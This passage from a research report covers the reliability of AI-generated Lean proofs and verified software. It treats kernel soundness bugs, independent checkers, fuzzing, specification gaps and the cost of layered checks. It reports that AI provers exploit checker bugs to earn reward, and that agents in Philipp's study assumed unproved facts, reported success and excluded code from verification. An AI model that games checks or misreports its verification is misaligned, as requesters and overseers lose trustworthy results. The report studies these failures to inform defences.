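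Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed more faults, which Lean's notes describe in detail. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find a fault in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent then used it to build two false proofs, both of which nanoda rejected. Another fault, in the kernel's test of whether an expression is a proposition, allowed a false proof that nanoda also accepted. The developers had to fix this fault twice because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the old code. The release also fixed a memory fault that could lead to a false proof on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

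| Faulty part of Lean | Fixed in version | A check that catches the resulting false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (DeepSeek proofs) | 4.20.0 | Asking for the theorem's axioms |
| Kernel, variables | 4.32.1 | Comparator |
| Kernel, nested definitions (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Kernel, stored comparisons | 4.33.1 | Nanoda |
| Kernel, test for propositions | 4.33.1 | Probably lean4lean, another checker |
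| Kernel, memory | 4.33.1 | Nanoda |
| Compiled computation (Trail of Bits) | 4.34.0, first release candidate | Permitting only the standard axioms |

The number of bugs found depends on how hard people look, as with the 511 fixes in the Formal Conjectures library, so this run of bugs doesn't show that Lean became less reliable in 2026. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, suggests that the July faults were found so close together because AI models had become strong enough to find them. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He noted that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another could appear tomorrow.

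### How independent the checkers are

De Moura finds the Collatz episode reassuring. The bug was a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic, and the developers fixed it within hours of hearing about it. The false proof also needed separate bugs in two programs by different people, so he concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that users keep both programs up to date.

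The August release weakens the argument about independence. The developers have stated how nanoda behaves for four of the kernel bugs in the table. Nanoda did not have three of them, but both the kernel and nanoda accepted a false proof based on the fourth, and the release notes mention no second, unrelated bug. Four cases are too few to estimate how often the programs share a bug, but they show that two teams implementing the same complicated rules can make mistakes in the same place.

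Lean4lean's developers adapted it from Lean's own kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena's page on the checker says that it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". It did share the Collatz bug, but Lean's developers believe that it does not have the August bug that nanoda missed. Adding only one of the two checkers would have let one of the false proofs through, while current versions of all three programs together would probably have caught both.

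Comparator supports only nanoda as an additional checker, and the sample configuration in its documentation leaves nanoda off. According to Lean's release notes, some of the 2026 bugs affect Comparator unless an external checker also runs. Anyone who expects dishonest submissions should switch nanoda on.

The developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena already runs existing checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. These counts cover only the faults that someone has thought to include in the set.

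Fast repairs help only people who install them. The developers fixed the Collatz bug in an hour. But fifteen months after the front-end bug was diagnosed, it was still letting unfinished proofs through because one server ran an old version of Lean. Research groups often stay on an old version deliberately, since their collections of problems may not compile on a new one.

### A wager on the next false proof

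The sceptics mainly argue that the designers of proof assistants had honest users in mind. A mathematician who makes a mistake is unlikely to stumble on a kernel bug and even less likely to build a whole proof around it. But an AI prover in training may make millions of attempts, and it receives a reward whenever the checker accepts one. A participant in Rute's thread observed that such a model will use any exploit it finds, because the exploit earns the same reward as a correct proof. A LessWrong post from January 2026 states the conclusion in its title, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. In December 2025, however, Rute wrote that AI-written proofs that exploit quirks of Lean to look believable had been rare so far.

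Von Hippel expects that to change, and has bet $256 on it with a Lean programmer named Thomas, who works at the Mathlib Initiative. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happen within a year of their announcement on LessWrong:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that attracts discussion, for example because it claims to settle a significant problem.
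- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- At least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers that the proof is flawed.

Thomas agrees with much of the pessimism. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he thinks people will probably notice quickly. Lean lets programmers inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to look odd when inspected another way. For instance, if the faulty definition in the Collatz proof is written as ordinary Lean source code, the front end rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation also has to use a few distinctive commands, which a reviewer can often find with a text search. Comparator exports the proof as data that cannot run, so experts can examine it safely for as long as they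 like.

He does worry about the size of proofs. People can audit a small Lean file by hand, but a language model can surround a small trick with millions of lines of ordinary proof.

The result of the bet will be hard to interpret. The flaw may be a subtle error in the formal statement, so von Hippel could win without any new bug in Lean. He can't win with a false proof that nobody exposes, although that would be the worst outcome for everyone who relies on the proof.

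### Famous theorems and obscure ones

The Collatz disproof was about as easy to doubt as a false proof can be. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture for enormous ranges of numbers without finding an exception, and anyone who hears of a disproof will want to know which number fails to reach 1. So many people examine such a claim that they are likely to find even a well-hidden trick.

Most of the statements that AI systems prove attract no such attention. Verifying software can require thousands of lemmas (small supporting theorems) that look plausible and interest nobody. Suppose an AI system proves 9,000 lemmas properly and one more by exploiting a kernel bug. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 9,001 proofs at random has about a 1% chance of reading the invalid one, and might not recognise it. The invalid proof is also more likely than the rest to matter, because a solver is most likely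 to rely on a bug when it can't find a valid proof, and a common reason for that failure is that the statement is false.

The DeepSeek episode is better evidence about such cases than the Collatz episode, because the affected theorems were competition problems that nobody had a particular reason to think false. Wang Jingting became suspicious of the proofs themselves, which DeepSeek had printed in its paper. The faulty miniF2F proof was one of hundreds in a download, and people found it only because the printed proofs had prompted them to search the rest. If DeepSeek had chosen two sound proofs for its appendix, the discovery might have taken much longer.

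For obscure theorems, most of the protection has to come from checks that run on every proof, such as the list of axioms, Comparator and a second kernel. Their advantage over human review is that a computer can repeat them each time the checker is repaired. A false proof that depends on a known bug should fail as soon as someone runs it through the corrected kernel. For this to work, the owner has to keep the proof in a form that newer versions can read, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Lean and its library change so quickly that files can stop compiling within months.

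## Faults outside what was specified or proved

Software can misbehave even when its formal statement is faithful and the proof is valid. The specification may leave out something users need, such as how the program should handle a damaged file. The proof may depend on a false assumption about the program's surroundings, for example that the network never delivers a message twice. A second proof checker can't catch either fault, because the proof is valid.

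### Fuzzing lean-zip

By February 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. De Moura reports that the Lean version passed zlib's tests and that Claude proved its main theorem with minimal human guidance. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In the version of the theorem that Lean (2026) published in June, the caller chooses the size limit.

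A compressor and a decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, although they wouldn't pass zlib's tests. The theorem also applies only to data that the library compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes giving the library, lean-zip, to a Claude agent over a weekend. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up when it learned that the code was proved. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105.8 million times. They found four crashing inputs, and the investigation revealed two faults.

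Both faults involve a number in a ZIP file's header that gives the size of the compressed data. lean-zip's archive parser tries to read that many bytes without first checking the number against the file's actual size. The standard unzip tool does make this check. A 156-byte file whose header gives the size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service that opens ZIP files with lean-zip. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's parser.

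The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may read in far more, overwriting other memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 until the developers released a fix on 14 April 2026. According to Lean's release notes, the fix turns the overflow into an out-of-memory error. Checking the size in lean-zip's parser would have protected the library from both faults.

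The search did not break any proved property, which is an obvious objection to the blog post's title. The faulty runtime code is separate from the kernel that checks proofs, and the post acknowledges that both faults lay outside the proofs. But someone who installs lean-zip runs the parser and the runtime along with the proved code, and a crash in any of them stops the program.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which kirancodes considers the more remarkable result. The proofs probably explain only part of this. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs, and the unproved parser had none of its own either.

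### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and must tolerate crashes and unreliable networks. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with a fuzzer that repeated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and produced system errors.

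| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old saved state before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool missed the message that the prover had crashed and reported success |

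The researchers also looked for errors in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct. They spent more than eight months on the study and found none. By contrast, a year's sample of 555 bugs from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

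Several of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. When the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, one crash occurred in code that Coq had generated from the proved program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory, a possibility the proof did not cover.

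Developers may also assume a property of the system itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, reports that the correctness proofs for a system called OpenVM assume that the argument linking its components is sound.

One of the two specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. Carrying out a money transfer twice, for example, would be a serious error. IronFleet did remove duplicate requests, so its users were not affected. But Fonseca and colleagues switched off that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because the consistency property they had proved, as they defined it, did not include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make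 that clear.

The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically amounted to a few hundred lines, so testing can focus on a small part of the system. The researchers built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Since they designed it after finding those bugs, it would probably detect a smaller share of new ones. One of its tools uses a form of mutation testing that disables random pieces of a program. To recreate the change to IronFleet, it needed an average of 18 attempts, 377 attempts or 8,015 attempts, depending on which function the researchers set it to alter.

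### Random programs for C compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. (This group is separate from the Yang-led groups in the patch and proof studies earlier in this report.) Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. It avoids code for which the C standard allows more than one result, since two correct compilers could then disagree. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, a method called differential testing. A compiler that disagreed with the rest was probably wrong.

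Over three years, testers reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. The commercial compilers showed both kinds of error within a few hours of testing.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end, which processes the C source. One made a comparison false when −1 was on the smaller side. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced numbers that were too large, but the next tool in the chain rejected them. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

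Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle section, which optimises the program, after the equivalent of about six years of testing on one processor. All the other compilers tested had bugs there. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find wrong-code bugs in the development version.

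### Why crashes are easier to catch than wrong answers

A fuzzer can search for crashes unattended, without being given the correct output, because a crash is an error in almost any program. Nine of the 11 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The other two gave wrong results, which a tester could recognise only by knowing what the servers should have returned. For example, a restarted Verdi server could answer as if earlier operations had never happened.

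One fuzzer isn't enough even for finding crashes. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) fuzzed existing and AI-written versions of ten utility programs and found 17 crashes and 7 hangs. A traditional fuzzer found 7 of the crashes and a more modern one found the other 10, with no overlap. The AI-written versions accounted for 5 of the 24 failures.

Testers call the difficulty of recognising wrong answers the oracle problem. One way to recognise them is to compare them with a reference solution. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes another, which compares related runs of the same program. Suppose a database table has a column of numbers, some of them missing. A tester asks for the rows where the number is greater than 5, then for those where it isn't, and finally for those where the comparison has no answer because the number is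 missing. Together, the three results should contain every row of the table. If they don't, the tester has found a bug without needing to know which rows each query should return. This method still requires someone to think of a relation that should hold.

Proof can replace fuzzing as a check for crashes, but it has the same limit. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which uses an existing fuzzing setup as the specification. It aims to prove that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, with no memory errors or failed assertions. The proof covers only the library calls made in that setup and relies on a model of the operating system. A program that ends normally with a wrong answer still satisfies the specification if no assertion checks that answer.

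### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose a theatre's booking system is proved never to sell a seat twice, but it always offers cancelled seats to customers from wealthy districts first. The theatre's owners would object, but they never wrote a rule against it. Millions of random bookings would cause no crashes, and no listed result would be wrong. If someone then adds the rule that a customer's district must not affect the order, a tester can easily check it by changing only the district and seeing whether the order changes.

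The same applies to security requirements. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs that code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, gives correct results and never stops abruptly. The proofs do not cover leaks through running time. SymCrypt's developers already know that timing matters, so they look for those leaks separately, using fuzzing and other leak-detection analysis on programs compiled for one family of processors.

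*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports similar gaps in security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The verifier confirmed all 49,280 facts it had to check across the collection. But for the network protocols and the encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers, it mostly showed only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflows. It did not show that the code computed the right results.

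One agent wrote an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM that worked only for the smallest setting. It passed the official tests for that setting and failed those for larger ones. An agent implementing SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, swapped two inputs when calculating encryption keys. When the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange succeeded because it did not use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

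Published standards made both errors easy to expose because other people had already written tests and compatible software for them. Custom business software rarely has either. Philipp also warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

The agents sometimes reduced what the proof covered. When one couldn't prove required facts, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp prohibited the practice. Agents then excluded code from verification in many places. Exclusions can't be banned automatically because some code, such as network connection handling, has to be excluded. A requester therefore needs to check both whether verification succeeded and which code it skipped.

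### How often requirements are missing

Philipp describes individual cases but does not count missing requirements, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count them for AI-written verified code. Counting them would require a complete list of what the requester wanted. A program can count specifications with no postcondition, as Misu and colleagues did, but it can't detect that a rule about fairness is missing.

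The available evidence suggests that AI systems often leave things out of the specifications they write. In *SWE-Proof*, agents that wrote their own specifications gained nothing from having to prove their code against them. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of issues resolved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. The agents could write code and proofs, but had trouble specifying what the code should do. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of system software often omit important behaviour. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that incorrect code can pass verification because the AI wrote a weak specification or copied the code's mistake into it.

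Some gaps in a specification are easy to expose with an example. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates. The specification required that an item be in the result exactly when it was in the original list and occurred once in the result. A language model wrote a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list meets the requirement because no item is in it, so none occurs in it once. Running the program on a single non-empty list would reveal the problem.

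The closest thing to a count comes from Kobeissi (2026), who presents in *Verification Theatre* 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that no proof covered. One of these, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. Kobeissi selected the libraries as a case study, so the figures don't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

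Some of the faults did not seem to take long to find. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), reported submitting four fixes for vulnerabilities and other defects within two days, and added a fifth finding a month later. A week after the first report, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that libcrux's makers had always explained the limits of their proofs to users. He also said they were revising their website and code documentation to describe the guarantees more clearly.

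## What a full check costs, worked through

None of the checks described so far catches every unintended solution, so a careful requester has to run several. The total cost depends on their order, how many solutions each one passes to the next, and how often the checks miss the same fault.

### Adding up a series of checks

Suppose each check examines only the solutions that the previous one accepted. As before, g is the share of good solutions at the start, t is the rate at which a check accepts good solutions, and f is the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If the checks miss independently, the share of unintended solutions left after k checks is:

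f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

The share of good solutions left is t₁ × t₂ × … × tₖ. Among the accepted solutions, the ratio of unintended to good is therefore:

(1 − g)/g × (f₁/t₁) × (f₂/t₂) × … × (fₖ/tₖ)

Suppose 1,000 solutions, 200 of them unintended, go through three checks that each accept 30% of unintended solutions and 95% of good ones. If the checks err independently, about 5 unintended solutions and 686 good ones pass all three, so less than 1% of the accepted solutions are unintended. The checks also reject about 114 good solutions. If all three checks miss the same 30% of unintended solutions, 60 unintended solutions pass and make up about 8% of those accepted.

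The order of the checks affects the cost but not which solutions survive, because a solution has to pass all of them. If check A costs a per solution and passes a share p, while check B costs b and passes a share q, then running A first costs a + p × b per solution, and running B first costs b + q × a. The check with the lowest cost per rejection should go first, so A should precede B if a/(1 − p) is smaller than b/(1 − q).

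Running the faster of two patch filters first can save many hours of machine time. LLM4PatchCorrect takes about 8 seconds per patch and Invalidator takes 186. On the 798 classical patches that both could process, running LLM4PatchCorrect first and then Invalidator on the patches it leaves would take about 9 hours. The reverse order would take over 42 hours and leave the same patches.

This rule usually puts human review last, but it counts a wrongful rejection as a success. LLM4PatchCorrect looks cheap per rejection partly because it rejects so many correct patches. Anyone using the rule should first drop the checks that reject too many correct solutions.

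### Why checks miss the same faults

Some faults are harder to notice than others, and this alone is enough to make misses overlap. Suppose half of all wrong patches are easy, so that any reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that any reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer misses 50% overall. Two reviewers who never communicate might be expected to miss 25% together, but they miss 1% of the easy patches and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. In general, if θ is the chance that a reviewer misses a given fault, then:

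share missed by both = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. This reasoning comes from research on running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies it to methods of finding faults, and shows that methods with different weaknesses can together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. In the example, a second reviewer who finds the hard patches easy and the easy ones hard would cut the joint misses to 9%.

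In the best-known experiment on the subject, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program.

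Failures overlap more when one model writes all the programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined programs from twelve language models. Majority votes achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

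Those experiments concern programs, but a recent study of AI code reviewers allows the same calculation for checks. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The reviewers could run code but couldn't see the developers' fix. Stronger tests and a later recheck of the labels classified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Opus, the largest model, missed 26 of the wrong patches at its medium effort setting, and Haiku, the smallest, missed 28 at high effort. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about 26 × 28 / 55 = 13 of the same patches, but they had 21 misses in common.

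*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two reviewers from the same model family together miss almost as much as one of them alone. Shen and colleagues' results are less extreme. Opus alone missed 47% of the wrong patches, Opus and Haiku together missed 38%, and a pair whose errors were independent would have missed 24%. Adding Haiku was worthwhile at less than a cent per review, but it caught only 5 of the 26 patches that Opus had missed.

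Checks can also be based on the same misreading of the request as the code they test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that language models had written and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code caught 25%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to expose. A requester can catch more of these faults with almost no extra work by having the tests written first.

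A less obvious problem arises when several checks use the same reference solution. Shen and colleagues looked at the 27 reviews that had rejected a correct patch and found that 18 described a real defect that the developers' own fix also contained. (Language models did this classification, and no person checked it.) A patch with such a defect would pass tests generated from the fix, a differential test against it, and a reading by someone who compares the two, because all three checks depend on the same fix. Formal statements have the same problem. If a specialist and a language model each compare the Lean version of Erdős problem 124 with the website's text, both will miss the hypothesis that the text omits.

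The reference also affects the apparent number of misses. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour the failing test checked. Some of the 21 patches that both reviewers "missed" may therefore be reasonable solutions.

### Case one: 798 patches and a learned filter

LLM4PatchCorrect had the best overall accuracy of the filters that Williams and colleagues compared. Of the 798 classical patches, 127 are correct and 671 are wrong. The filter keeps 45% of the correct patches, or about 57, and 13% of the wrong ones, or about 87. So 60% of the patches it keeps are wrong, and it rejects 70 of the 127 correct ones.

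Suppose one person then reads every survivor, taking 8.9 minutes on each, and errs as often as the students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Those students accepted 91% of correct patches and 76% of wrong ones.

| Stage | Correct patches left | Wrong patches left | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 127 | 671 | |
| After the filter | 57 | 87 | 1.8 machine hours |
| After one reader | 52 | 66 | 21 hours of reading |

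More than half of the patches that pass both checks are still wrong. Without the filter, the same reader would spend 118 hours, and about 81% of the accepted patches would be wrong. The filter improves the result a lot, but few requesters would be satisfied either way.

The estimate assumes that the reader and the filter miss wrong patches independently. If the wrong patches that pass the filter are also the most convincing to people, up to 87 could get through both. The reading speed and error rates come from a dozen students who didn't know the code, and a maintainer might do considerably better. The filter may also do worse on other patches. On those from RepairLLaMA, it kept only 37% of the correct patches and caught 77% of the wrong ones, so about half of the patches it kept were wrong.

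The saving of 97 hours applies only to someone who has to judge every patch, for example to build a training set. A developer who needs one fix per bug can stop at the first correct patch and saves much less time. LLM4PatchCorrect also rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs for which the repair tools had found one.

### Case two: 1,000 formal statements and a language model

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report the precision, recall and accuracy of their language-model audit of Lean statements, but not how often it wrongly flags a sound item. The missing rate follows from the other three. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, recall was 0.91, precision 0.24 and accuracy 54.6%. Let p be the share of items that are faulty:

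- Faults found: 0.91p
- Faults missed: 0.09p
- False alarms: 0.91p × 0.76/0.24 = 2.88p

Missed faults and false alarms together make up the 45.4% of answers that were wrong, so 2.97p = 0.454 and p is about 15%. False alarms are then 44% of all items and sound items are 85%, so the model wrongly flagged about 52% of sound items. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning gives 35%.

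Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 new statements are faulty and that these rates still hold.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty statements flagged | 91 | 87 |
| Sound statements flagged | 468 | 317 |
| Total sent to a specialist | 559 | 404 |
| Faulty statements missed | 9 | 13 |
| Price of the model | $75 | $149 |

With GPT-5.2, a specialist has to read more than half of the statements, and only one in six of those is faulty. The audit still misses 9% of the faults. If the specialist then overlooks one in five of the flagged faults, 27 of the original 100 faults remain undetected.

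Nobody has published how long a specialist takes to read each statement, so half an hour at $100 an hour is only a guess. At that rate, reading the statements GPT-5.2 flagged would take 280 hours and cost about $28,000, nearly 400 times the price of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $74 more than GPT-5.2 and misses four more faults, but it would save about $7,750 of the specialist's time. Choosing a model by its price per statement would therefore be a mistake.

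The weakest assumption is that the rates apply to whole statements. They are rates per question, and the audit asks six questions about each statement. If a "yes" to any of the six sends a statement to a specialist, specialists could receive far more than 52% of sound statements. But a sound statement might raise fewer alarms than the test problems did, because many of those contained some error.

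Newer models change the estimate a lot. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, asked a single question per statement, caught 82% of inconsistent statements and wrongly rejected about 5% of consistent ones, judged by the original expert labels. At those rates, a specialist would read only 130 of the same 1,000 statements, but the check would miss 18 of the 100 faults. A requester would have to decide whether saving 429 readings justifies missing nine more faults.

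### What checking costs beside solving

FrontierMath Erdős gives unusually clear costs for producing solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each AI model $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems within that limit, so they estimated an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. Including later attempts with larger budgets, they spent more than $220,000 on five solutions, or about $44,000 each.

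A specialist can audit a statement for a few hundred dollars, which looks small next to the cost of these solutions. The audit can happen before or after the solver runs, and the best time depends on its price. Auditing first avoids wasting attempts on faulty statements. If one statement in ten is faulty and five models will each spend $300 on each statement, auditing first saves an average of $150 per statement, so it is worthwhile only if the audit costs less than that. Otherwise it is cheaper to wait and audit only the statements that receive an accepted proof.

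Waiting also has a risk. If seven of the 68 statements were so badly written that any model could prove them, nine proofs would pass, but only two would be genuine. The reader would have to be very reliable, because the other seven would be unintended solutions.

Trusted statements and reference solutions are one-off costs. If preparing one costs F and it helps to check n solutions, the checking cost per solution is:

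F/n + machine cost + share sent to a person × cost of a person's reading

A Lean statement needs a careful audit once, and a computer can then check any number of proofs of it, so the effort of that audit matters less as more solvers attempt the same problem. The First Proof project instead had AI systems write proofs in ordinary language. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. That makes 78 to 117 reports, and the organisers would need a new set for every new AI system.

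A check can take a lot of one-off work to build and still be unreliable. Another FrontierMath collection uses a custom program to check the answer to each open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom call these programs labour-intensive and error-prone, and two problems were withdrawn in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

For code, writing a reference solution takes roughly as much time as it saves over a dozen patches, going by the figures given earlier. Developers in METR's 2025 study took about 1.3 hours to write their own solution to an issue. A reader needs about nine minutes to judge a small patch without a reference solution and just over two minutes with one, a saving of nearly seven minutes per patch. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the issues in METR's study involved much larger changes than the patches in the reading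 experiments. It also applies only to someone judging many solutions to one problem, since a requester who wants a single fix could use the reference.

Shen and colleagues paid between $0.002 and $0.12 for each AI review of a small patch, depending on the model and effort setting. Raising Opus from low to medium effort cost 41 cents for each additional wrong patch caught. Raising it from medium to high caught only one more, at a cost of $2.30. They estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. At that rate, Opus at medium effort would review 1,000 patches for $95, catch 88 of the 167 wrong ones and reject 48 good ones. About 9% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong, compared with 17% before the review.

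Reading the reviewer's comments as well as the verdict could catch some of the remaining errors. Across all models and settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, and in 111 of them the reviewer described the defect that the test exposed.

Commercial review costs much more. Anthropic's Code Review, which sends a team of agents to examine each pull request, costs $15 to $25 per review and takes 20 minutes on average. These figures come from *AI code review · billing model comparison* by Codacy, a competitor, which cites Anthropic's documentation. At $100 an hour, nine minutes of a developer's time costs about $15, so this kind of review isn't obviously cheaper than having a person read a small patch. Its main attraction may be that people don't have time to review the code themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company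 had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests were getting only a quick skim.

The quality of the surrounding code also affects the price. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review and fix 465 pull requests. Each additional point on a 1-to-10 scale of code maintainability was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. That adds up to a difference of roughly 22% to 35% between typical unhealthy and healthy code in their sample. Larger files appear to account for the link.

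As of 29 October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set as solved. Many of those solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. At half an hour per statement, one specialist would need more than 350 hours to read every statement in that release once.

### Costs that nobody reports

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI code review report precision and adoption but not cost. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a similar complaint by Terence Tao about AI mathematics, where the number of attempts and the computing cost often go undisclosed. Several other figures that a real budget would need also seem to be unpublished:

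- the hours a specialist takes to audit a research-level formal statement
- the cost of writing and reviewing the trusted statements in FrontierMath Erdős
- the hours that First Proof's referees spent on each submission
- the number of false alarms in the AI audits of AnnalsChallenge, and the time people took to dismiss them
- the minutes METR's maintainers spent on each patch
- the share of wrong patches that commercial AI reviewers miss at their current prices
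- how often an AI reviewer and a human reviewer miss the same fault
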